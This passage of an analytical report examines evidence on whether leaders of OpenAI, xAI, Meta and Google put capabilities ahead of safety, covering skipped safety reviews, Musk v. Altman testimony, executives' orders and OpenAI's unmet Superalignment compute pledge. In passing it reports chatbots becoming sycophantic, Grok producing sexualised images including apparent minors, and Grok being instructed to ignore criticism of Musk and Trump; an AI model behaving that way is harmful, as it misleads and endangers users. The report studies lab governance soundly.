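Hedley thought that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of starting a war. That isn't reassuring, but it means objections could work. If OpenAI had been enforcing an unwritten rule against safety at the time, the objectors would probably have lost influence instead of stopping the plan.

### Reviews that OpenAI may have skipped

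The most specific evidence about safety involves the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. Former insiders have described three occasions, from late 2022 to late 2023, when someone allegedly bypassed the board or misreported its decisions.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without completing the required review. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about it from an employee who stopped her as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told *The New Yorker* that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

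That winter Altman also told the board that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found out that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo took place in 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo almost certainly describes the same episode in a section about Altman "lying to Mira" about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer.

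David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, also testified about the Turbo story, as an expert witness for Musk. His testimony is not a third confirmation of the story, because Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that Altman released the model without a review and falsely said that none was needed. On that assumption, Schizer said that no board should tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He may well be right about that. Piedmont Exedra reports that he had earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case.

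Sutskever's testimony doesn't add much either. He said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board's review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. The account therefore depends on Murati, who was in a position to know what Altman had told her. Her testimony is good evidence that he said something untrue about the lawyers, but it doesn't establish that the model skipped its review.

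The three episodes together are stronger evidence than the Turbo dispute alone, because the accounts don't all come from Murati. McCauley learned of the India test from an employee, and Toner found out separately about the additions to GPT-4. So it seems fairly likely that people at the top of OpenAI were lax about safety reviews in this period. Whether they had a policy of being lax is a separate question. The table applies the four working tests to these episodes and to Microsoft's veto.

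| Episode | Did someone with the final say decide? | Did they know of a danger? | Was there a safer alternative? | Did it change what people did afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test | Unclear; Microsoft ran the test, and no order from Altman has emerged | They may have known of the missing review, but no warning about the test itself is public | Yes, finishing the review first | Unknown; the breach apparently had few consequences |
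| Additions to GPT-4 | Altman misreported the approvals; who decided to go ahead is unclear | Someone knew the additions were controversial | Yes, waiting for approval | Unknown |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman, if Murati is right | No evidence that anyone thought the model dangerous | Yes, sending it to the board | Unknown, since the review may have taken place |
| Microsoft's veto over mergers | Yes, OpenAI agreed to the contract | Amodei had warned Altman that the charter promise mattered most | Yes, refusing the term, perhaps at the cost of the deal | Yes, it bound OpenAI |

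Only the veto comes close to passing all four tests, and it concerned mergers, not testing or launches. In the other cases, OpenAI had a rule that required a safety review, and someone may have broken it. Justice White argued in *Pembaur* that breaking a rule isn't the same as having a policy against it. Any such breach would become a policy only if Altman learned of it and let the breaches continue, or told managers that the next model could skip its review too.

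The India test is the most promising candidate for this. If Altman knew about the breach and kept it from the board, he at least tolerated it, and that could count against the company under the Australian culture test. But tolerating one breach, perhaps to avoid a row with Microsoft, does not amount to a general rule.

In the other two episodes, Altman allegedly claimed, falsely, that the safety committee had approved the features and that the lawyers had cleared the model. Similarly, in 2024 he told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a multi-trillion-dollar chip venture. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. If everyone at OpenAI had understood that launches came first, Altman wouldn't have needed these claims. They suggest that he thought his colleagues expected safety approval and would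 notice if it were missing. That is evidence against an unwritten policy that staff knew about and leaders enforced, though not against the idea that Altman privately found the reviews a nuisance.

### What the witnesses said

Toner and McCauley both voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and lost their seats when he returned days later. Toner testified that no single event had caused the decision, and described a pattern of poor candour and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley similarly said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and worried that their oversight was weakening just as the stakes for AI safety were rising, as Piedmont Exedra reports.

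Neither described an instruction to neglect safety. But resistance to oversight affects who has the final say. If directors don't hear that a model has skipped a review, they can't object, and the chief executive decides something the board thought it controlled. The lab's policy could then become quite different in practice, without any vote by the board formally in charge of safety.

Toner's disagreements with OpenAI also affect how much weight her testimony deserves. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised the company and praised Anthropic, which Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also recalled that she was the director most in favour of merging with Anthropic when the board briefly discussed it after Altman's removal, though he didn't know which side had proposed the merger.

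Murati's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with the charge that Altman put capabilities first. She told the court that Altman would say one thing to one colleague and "completely the opposite" to another, that he was "creating chaos", and that he had sometimes deceived her (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She complained mainly about disorder, which is almost the opposite of a consistent rule. Disorder can still harm safety, since a review is easy to skip when nobody knows who has approved what, but the harm would then come from bad management, much as it does in Rasmussen's account of drift.

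Murati had gone further in private, if the journalist Karen Hao's reporting is right. Fortune (2025) repeats Hao's account that in 2023 Murati told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, while Sutskever said that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button". Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and it had grown in value since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His company would gain if OpenAI lost customers, but he stood to lose money himself if his testimony damaged OpenAI. That makes his criticism somewhat more credible than an ordinary competitor's would be, but it doesn't make up for his reliance on Murati.

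Rosie Campbell, a staff member rather than an executive or director, worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, until the company dissolved the team in 2024. Testifying for Musk's side, she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products while she worked there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Asked about the computing power OpenAI got through Microsoft, she said the company needed it for commercial products but "not necessarily" to achieve its mission.

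Campbell saw the change happen gradually from inside OpenAI, as a staff member would if the company were drifting. An unwritten policy might have looked the same to her, because she had no reason to be present when Altman and his executives discussed launches.

Altman disputed much of this. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading people, Altman said he didn't know what they had testified but disagreed with it. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also defended the company's turn towards profit. He said OpenAI's early success with a video game had convinced its founders that they needed far more computing power, but charitable donors had given only about $50 million of the hundreds of millions or more they needed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*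 reports that he argued a for-profit structure was the only way to fund AI that was both safe and powerful.

Altman had more to lose from the case than almost anyone, since Musk wanted the court to remove him. But his explanation, essentially competitive pressure, is a plausible account of why OpenAI needed investors, though it doesn't explain why a model might go without a review that would have cost very little compared with training it.

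Musk talked a lot about safety but offered little evidence about it. Asked what he knew of OpenAI's safety procedures, he replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). That argument is about companies in general and would apply equally to his own AI company, xAI. The judge had ruled before the trial that his involvement in xAI was relevant to his credibility.

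### Does dishonesty point to a policy?

Altman's alleged dishonesty, on which much of the case against him rests, is weaker evidence of disregard for safety than it seems. According to Farrow and Marantz, the private papers accuse him of misleading people about safety requirements, but also of offering the same job to two people and telling conflicting stories about who would appear on a live stream. If he misled people about nearly everything, we can learn little about his attitude to safety in particular from the fact that he also misled them about safety reviews.

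An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a chief executive is honest about everything except safety reviews, and that the probability of this pattern is 0.5 if the lab has a directive to put capabilities first and 0.05 if it has only drifted into doing so. The likelihood ratio is 10, which would raise a 20% probability of a directive to 71%. If the chief executive instead misleads people about many subjects, we would expect some falsehoods about safety reviews in either case, with probabilities of perhaps 0.6 under a directive and 0.4 under drift. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability of a directive rises only to 27%.

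So the more evidence there is that Altman was dishonest in general, the less his statements about safety reviews support the idea of a policy. The same evidence makes his denials less credible, so it doesn't help him much. A dishonest chief executive may still be dangerous at a frontier lab, as Sutskever argued, because a board can't manage risks it doesn't hear about.

### What the verdict decided

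On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours and describes the verdict as "essentially on a technicality". Local News Matters had explained before deliberations that the jury's verdict would count only if Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed to follow it. OpenAI, which had dismissed the accusations throughout as sour grapes from a competitor, won the case. Musk attacked the judge and said he would appeal.

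The verdict therefore settled nothing about safety, or about whether Altman misled his board. In the tobacco litigation, Judge Kessler heard the evidence and wrote detailed findings about what the companies knew and intended. Nobody has done that for the testimony in Oakland, so it remains a set of sworn claims, some of which conflict. Even a win for Musk would mainly have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI.

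The trial offers modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. Musk's lawyers had access to internal documents, and a memo ranking capabilities above safety would have supported their claim that the company had abandoned its mission. Press coverage of the trial mentions no such memo. This is better evidence than OpenAI's own silence, because Musk's lawyers wanted to find one and show it to the jury. But they were mostly looking for evidence about money and control, and someone investigating OpenAI's safety practices would have asked for different files, such as the safety board's records on GPT-4 Turbo.

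## Have direct orders from leaders been documented?

Yes, but no leader is on record ordering staff to accept a greater risk of catastrophe to get a more capable model. Leaders at Google, OpenAI and xAI have told staff to hurry or to make a product more popular. A few leaders have reportedly asked for looser safeguards, mostly on what chatbots may say or show users.

An order to go faster leaves managers to decide what to cut, and they may or may not cut safety testing. An order to grow a product gives staff a reason to remove whatever users find annoying. Only an order to loosen a safeguard puts safety second directly, and even that may be reasonable if the safeguard was blocking harmless requests.

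### Orders to go faster

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to hundreds of Google DeepMind staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that they would have to "turbocharge" their efforts. The full memo appears in The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Brin called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended coming in at least every weekday, though Google's policy asked for only three days, according to Fortune (2025). A paragraph headed "Speed" was about how quickly products and internal tools ran, not when to launch them. Brin didn't mention safety in the memo or tell anyone to shorten a safety test.

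Brin did tell staff that code mattered most, because AGI would arrive "when the AI improves itself". Anthropic wrote its threshold on automated research for that ability, so Brin was pointing researchers towards one of the more dangerous goals in the field without mentioning precautions. But a short motivational memo is weak evidence about a company's precautions, and Google DeepMind issued a version of its safety framework the same month.

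Brin's authority was also unclear. He sat on Alphabet's board but had no executive job, and Demis Hassabis ran the lab. Still, staff had reason to take Brin seriously. One of Reuters' sources said he backed Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became the central figure in shaping Google's Gemini models after a promotion in 2025.

Elon Musk had the authority to give orders at xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he told all its staff in a February 2026 meeting, which he then posted online, that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". He reorganised the company around four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video and a software company run by AI agents. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes him as saying he had parted with some staff to "improve speed of execution". Musk was comparing xAI's speed with its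 rivals' and didn't say what should happen when speed and safety conflict, though managers could probably guess that he would prefer speed.

An older example of the effects of such pressure comes from Microsoft, which isn't one of the five labs but sold products built on OpenAI's models. In October 2022 it cut its ethics and society team, which checked products for possible harms, to about seven people from a peak of roughly 30. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that this was why much of the team had to move elsewhere. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team the following March, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible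 AI teams*. The company replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing, and it kept a separate office that wrote its rules for responsible AI.

Platformer obtained a recording, so there is little doubt about what Montgomery said. It is only second-hand evidence of what Nadella and Scott ordered, though. They may have demanded speed and left Montgomery to decide who would pay for it. (Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India dates from the same period, but that may be a coincidence.)

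Former OpenAI staff have alleged that the company similarly rushed GPT-4o in 2024, a claim that is easier to judge alongside the dates of the model's tests. Orders to hurry are generally very weak evidence of a capabilities-first policy, because almost any company with strong competitors gives them.

### Orders to grow a product

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Associated Press (2025) lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse among the delayed projects. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey,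 2025) reports that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. None of the projects named in these reports was safety research.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared earlier code reds when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal.

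The memo doesn't fit well with the view that OpenAI is racing recklessly to AGI. Schechner and colleagues describe Altman as putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of AGI, and he delayed autonomous agents, which are among the systems that worry safety researchers most. The memo may have mattered more for ordinary users. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", meaning that OpenAI should learn more from users' reactions to ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* warns that this could make models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. An order to grow a product can therefore weaken a safeguard even if the order doesn't mention it.

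Musk seems to have given something like a direct order at xAI. After leaving his government job in May 2025, he spent much of his time at the company's offices. He promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talked to Grok, in meeting after meeting, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Within weeks xAI released a flirtatious companion whose written instructions called for the user's "undivided adoration". The company had previously advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By that summer it had changed the rule, and staff were labelling such material for training.

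### Orders to loosen a safeguard

Siddiqui and colleagues don't report any order from Musk to remove a particular safeguard. The accounts of what he wanted are more general. One former employee said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is in a custody dispute with him, said he often showed her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for being bold about what others find offensive. Both accounts suggest he wanted Grok to be less restrained, but an instruction to make it "more based" doesn't specify which filter to remove.

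The same former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. This is an exaggeration, but not a huge one, as Siddiqui and colleagues found that the AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that in eleven days around New Year 2026, Grok generated 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said Grok would refuse anything illegal and that he knew of no naked images of minors. xAI later advertised for more safety staff.

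A written instruction in a product may not come from the company's leaders. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk "was not involved at any point". Babuschkin had reason to protect Musk, his boss, but he reversed the change as soon as people noticed it.

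In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on what staff and contractors should accept when training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but it called the passages allowing these conversations errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them. Perhaps nobody who approved the rules had read every page. The rules were a stated policy on content, but they don't identify a leader who asked for these permissions.

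Internal Meta messages about Mark Zuckerberg's role became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted the chatbot rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and adults to have "racier" conversations. The next month, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI refused, "stating Mark decision". The documents the state cited include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

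Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, with some justification. According to another message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic chats with characters under 18. He agreed on the second point with Meta's heads of child safety policy and global safety, who had objected to those under-age characters a month earlier.

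The refusal of parental controls is still the best-documented case of a lab's leader rejecting a specific safeguard. The main weakness in the evidence is the phrase "Mark decision", which an employee heard from managers who may have been using the boss's name to end an argument. The meeting summary makes it more believable that the decision was his, since it shows that he generally wanted fewer restrictions. If he did decide it, the refusal meets at least three of the four working tests: he had the final say, parental controls were a real alternative and the people who wanted them lost. The messages don't show how much he knew about the danger. Any limits he did want worked badly. At the trial, the state presented internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*.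 Meta had withdrawn its AI companions from teenagers in January 2026 until it could build a new version.

Brin's memo is the only documented request for looser safeguards in a leader's own words. Under the heading "No punting", he wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is a refusal or an evasive answer). He said Google had to stop building "nanny products" and trust its users. He didn't say which filters should go, and it isn't clear whether Google removed any because of the memo. The Verge's article includes no reply from the company.

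### Do any of these orders concern catastrophic risk?

Only one of the cases directly involves weapons that could kill thousands of people, and in that one the leader allegedly ordered more safety work. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI fired in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim alleges that Musk told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored him.

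Kim says he repeatedly warned colleagues that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and in July 2025 proposed testing it more rigorously and training it to refuse dangerous questions. By Kim's account, Ba called AI safety "useless" and wasn't concerned that Grok might help someone produce anthrax. In August 2025 Ba allegedly misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one, and Musk had to intervene. Ba fired Kim the next month, in the week Kim was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders.

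Ba's alleged preference for an unsafe model over a weak one is the clearest case here of someone ranking capabilities above safety. But if Kim is right, Ba was disobeying Musk, so this preference wasn't xAI's policy unless Musk knew of it and let it stand. On the night he was fired, Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back and got no answer. Ba stayed until February 2026, when he announced his departure, as Field (2026) reported in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* But an unanswered message is weak evidence that Musk approved.

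Kim's allegations are untested, and xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim also has a reason to say he was trying to carry out Musk's wishes when Ba fired him, because it helps his case. His account seems to contradict the former employee who said Musk saw safety as censorship, but both could be right, because Musk may want tests for biological weapons and still dislike filters on sex and offensive jokes. Kim also says Musk wanted Grok to reject anything "woke".

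How relevant the other orders are to catastrophic risk depends on whether the same people and safeguards deal with both kinds of harm. At xAI they partly overlapped, since the team of two or three also had to stop users from building cyberweapons. A manager who took Brin's complaint about filters literally would apply it to those that block help with biological weapons, though Brin was probably thinking of everyday refusals. Meta's parental controls would not have reduced the risk from either kind of weapon. Zuckerberg's handling of them is some evidence of how he weighs objections from safety staff, but he might weigh a warning about a biological weapon quite differently.

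| Order | Source | Kind | Was safety named as the thing to give way? | Was it carried out? | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella and Scott, 2022: get OpenAI's models to customers quickly | Recording of a vice president describing the pressure | Go faster | No | Yes, and Microsoft broke up its ethics team | Investment in responsible AI was rising |
| Zuckerberg, 2024: fewer restrictions, no parental controls | Meeting summary and staff messages | Loosen a safeguard | Yes, if he rejected the controls himself | Apparently | The state cherry-picked; he wanted limits for minors |
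| Meta's content standards, public in 2025: allow "romantic or sensual" chats with children | Internal document that Meta confirmed | Loosen a safeguard; no leader identified | No | Partly; Meta admitted uneven enforcement | The passages were errors |
| Brin, February 2025: work longer, stop building "nanny products" | Full text of the memo | Go faster; loosen safeguards | He named filters, but not safety | Unclear | None in The Verge's article |
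| Musk, 2025: keep users talking to Grok for longer | Two unnamed people | Grow a product | No | Yes | No comment |
| Musk, undated: make Grok "based" or "unhinged" | St. Clair and a former employee | Loosen safeguards | Yes, according to the former employee | xAI relaxed its limits, but the link to an order is unproven | Grok refuses illegal requests |
| Musk, by 2025: test models properly | Kim's lawsuit | Strengthen safeguards | No | Ba ignored it, Kim alleges | No immediate comment |
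| Altman, December 2025: "code red" for ChatGPT | Press reports of the memo; Chen's interview | Grow a product | No | Yes | A way to focus staff, used before |
| Musk, February 2026: "velocity and acceleration" | Meeting that Musk posted online | Go faster | No | He reorganised xAI | Musk published it himself |

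## What do computing budgets, dissolved teams and resignations show?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI smarter than people, and by most accounts it delivered a small fraction of that. This is the clearest case on record of a lab's leaders refusing resources to safety work, though whether they were applying a general rule is much less clear. OpenAI has since broken up several safety teams, and staff have left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, but none of the best-known people who left has described an order to put capabilities first.

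### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the promise when it launched the Superalignment team, co-led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set out a plan to solve the problem within four years by building an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then running it on vast amounts of computing power. The team therefore depended on chips more than most safety researchers do.

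OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the announcement it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down it spread the same 20% over four years and said it expected many teams to contribute. A reader couldn't tell how much of the total the new team would get, or when. According to one of the six people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

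All six agreed that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn reports that executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

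In a later *New Yorker* investigation, quoted by thezvi, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This article and Kahn's support each other, but the team had only about 25 members when it closed. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the two articles' sources can't be counted as ten independent witnesses.

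Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and moved its members to other parts of the company. Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

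### A fixed slice of a growing total

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but it is good enough for an illustration. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and the total tripled every year.

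| Date | Total | Promised 20 units as a share of the total | What a constant 20% share would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 units | 20% | 20 units |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 60 |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 180 |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 540 |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 1,620 |

By the end of the four years, a constant 20% share would be 81 times as large as the fixed amount. OpenAI never promised a constant share, though many people understood the pledge that way.

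The estimate of 1% to 2% is also a share of the company's computing power, while the pledge was a share of the July 2023 stock. If the estimate describes the team's position in May 2024, when the total would have been about 250 units, the team had 2.5 to 5 units, or between an eighth and a quarter of the 20 units pledged. If the promise meant 5 units a year, the team was getting between half and all of what it was owed. If OpenAI meant to supply most of the computing power in the fourth year, it hadn't yet broken the promise when it closed the team.

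This lenient reading has a serious weakness. An executive who planned to supply the chips later could have told Leike to wait, but Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Keeping the promise would also have become easy, since on these numbers the full 20 units would have taken less than 1% of OpenAI's chips in July 2026. OpenAI may even have supplied them without announcing it, since many teams were supposed to contribute and their alignment work could easily add up to 20 units by now. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle this.

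### Policy, poor planning or a way to keep staff?

Members of the Superalignment team say that they kept losing contests for chips and that their complaints changed nothing, which is roughly what an enforced unwritten policy would produce. Drift doesn't explain this shortage well after Leike complained, because Murati then knew that the company was far below its target. OpenAI had also warned in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so its leaders can't say they didn't know of the danger.

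But this concerns only one team's budget. To infer a general rule, we would need to know how other teams fared. If OpenAI also turned down most requests from its product and capabilities researchers, the Superalignment team was facing an ordinary shortage of chips. Kahn's sources don't give a refusal rate for any other team.

The executives may also have doubted that the Superalignment team's work was the best kind of safety research. By Kahn's account, Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building much more than developing theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Someone who held that view could have withheld chips from the team while sincerely believing that OpenAI was doing enough for safety. Leike would still have had good reason to be angry, since the company had publicly promised to support his kind of research.

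There is plenty of evidence of poor planning. It is hard to put a target in a quarterly budget if nobody has decided what it means. Kahn's sources disagree about when the computing shortage began. Five of them said it got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, never came back to work, and he had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. On their account, the shortage was partly a result of office politics. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning, which suggests that OpenAI never properly budgeted for the pledge.

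Leike has suggested a less innocent explanation, telling Farrow and Marantz that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". He was describing the pledge's effect and may not have known what Altman intended. He also joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. But his remark fits Murati's reported answer quite well, because a company that announces a target it considers unrealistic must have some purpose other than meeting it. If that is what happened, OpenAI's leaders misled researchers because they wanted to keep them, which is discreditable but isn't a rule against safety.

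Most likely, executives knowingly declined to keep a promise that nobody had properly defined. This makes an unwritten capabilities-first policy somewhat more likely, mostly because of the reply to Leike. The shortfall is weaker evidence because it would be common under drift too. The budgets for the second half of 2023 would help to settle the question, since managers who meant to keep the promise and later changed their minds would have set chips aside for it at some point.

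### How much do the labs spend on safety?

Anthropic appears to be the only one of the five labs to have published a figure for the computing power it uses on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that labs report three things, including how they allocate computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing in the week of July 13 to 20, and research led by AI used about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead reports that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, possibly because it combined the two figures into a range.

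Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 1% to 2% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic cares several times as much about safety. Anthropic's figure is a share of research computing, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, while the OpenAI estimate is a share of all the company's computing. If research took up half of Anthropic's chips (an invented figure), the 6% would be 3% of the company's total. Anthropic's figure also covers all of its safety research in one week of 2026, whereas the OpenAI estimate covers one team two or three years earlier. The share also depends on what a lab counts as safety, and OpenAI could report a much larger one if it included its new monitoring.

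A low share of computing power for safety doesn't show whether the rest went to capability research or to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among all three. When the lab in the model moves chips from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but safety researchers have learned more by then. In Gan's baseline case, making this move early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research.

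The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows, but the structure of the model is still useful for judging the labs. Leaders who cared only about reaching AGI first could set a generous safety budget by serving fewer customers. So when OpenAI's researchers complained that the best hardware went to work that made money, they were accusing the company of favouring revenue, which is somewhat different from racing to AGI.

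The figures for staff are no better. When the labs declined to say how many people worked on safety, a columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count them from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and people paid bounties for finding flaws, but it could easily have missed people with vague job titles. Anthropic said its own figure of 119 was materially too low, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected. Only the labs could supply a better number, but none of these three did so.

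Even the total number of employees is uncertain. In September 2026 Jasmine Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab staff. That implies roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, though Wang may have been counting different companies at a later date. The signatories outnumber the safety staff Glass.ai found by nearly four to one, so worry about the pace of development probably extends well beyond the safety teams.

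### The teams OpenAI broke up

The Superalignment team was the first of several that OpenAI dissolved or rearranged.

| Team | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness, where Rosie Campbell worked | Dissolved in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Lost one head in July 2024 and the next by April 2025 | Several teams; OpenAI hired a new head in 2026 |
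| Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public | Disbanded in February 2026 | Other teams |
| Safety Systems | Its head, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July 2026 | A combined research and safety organisation |

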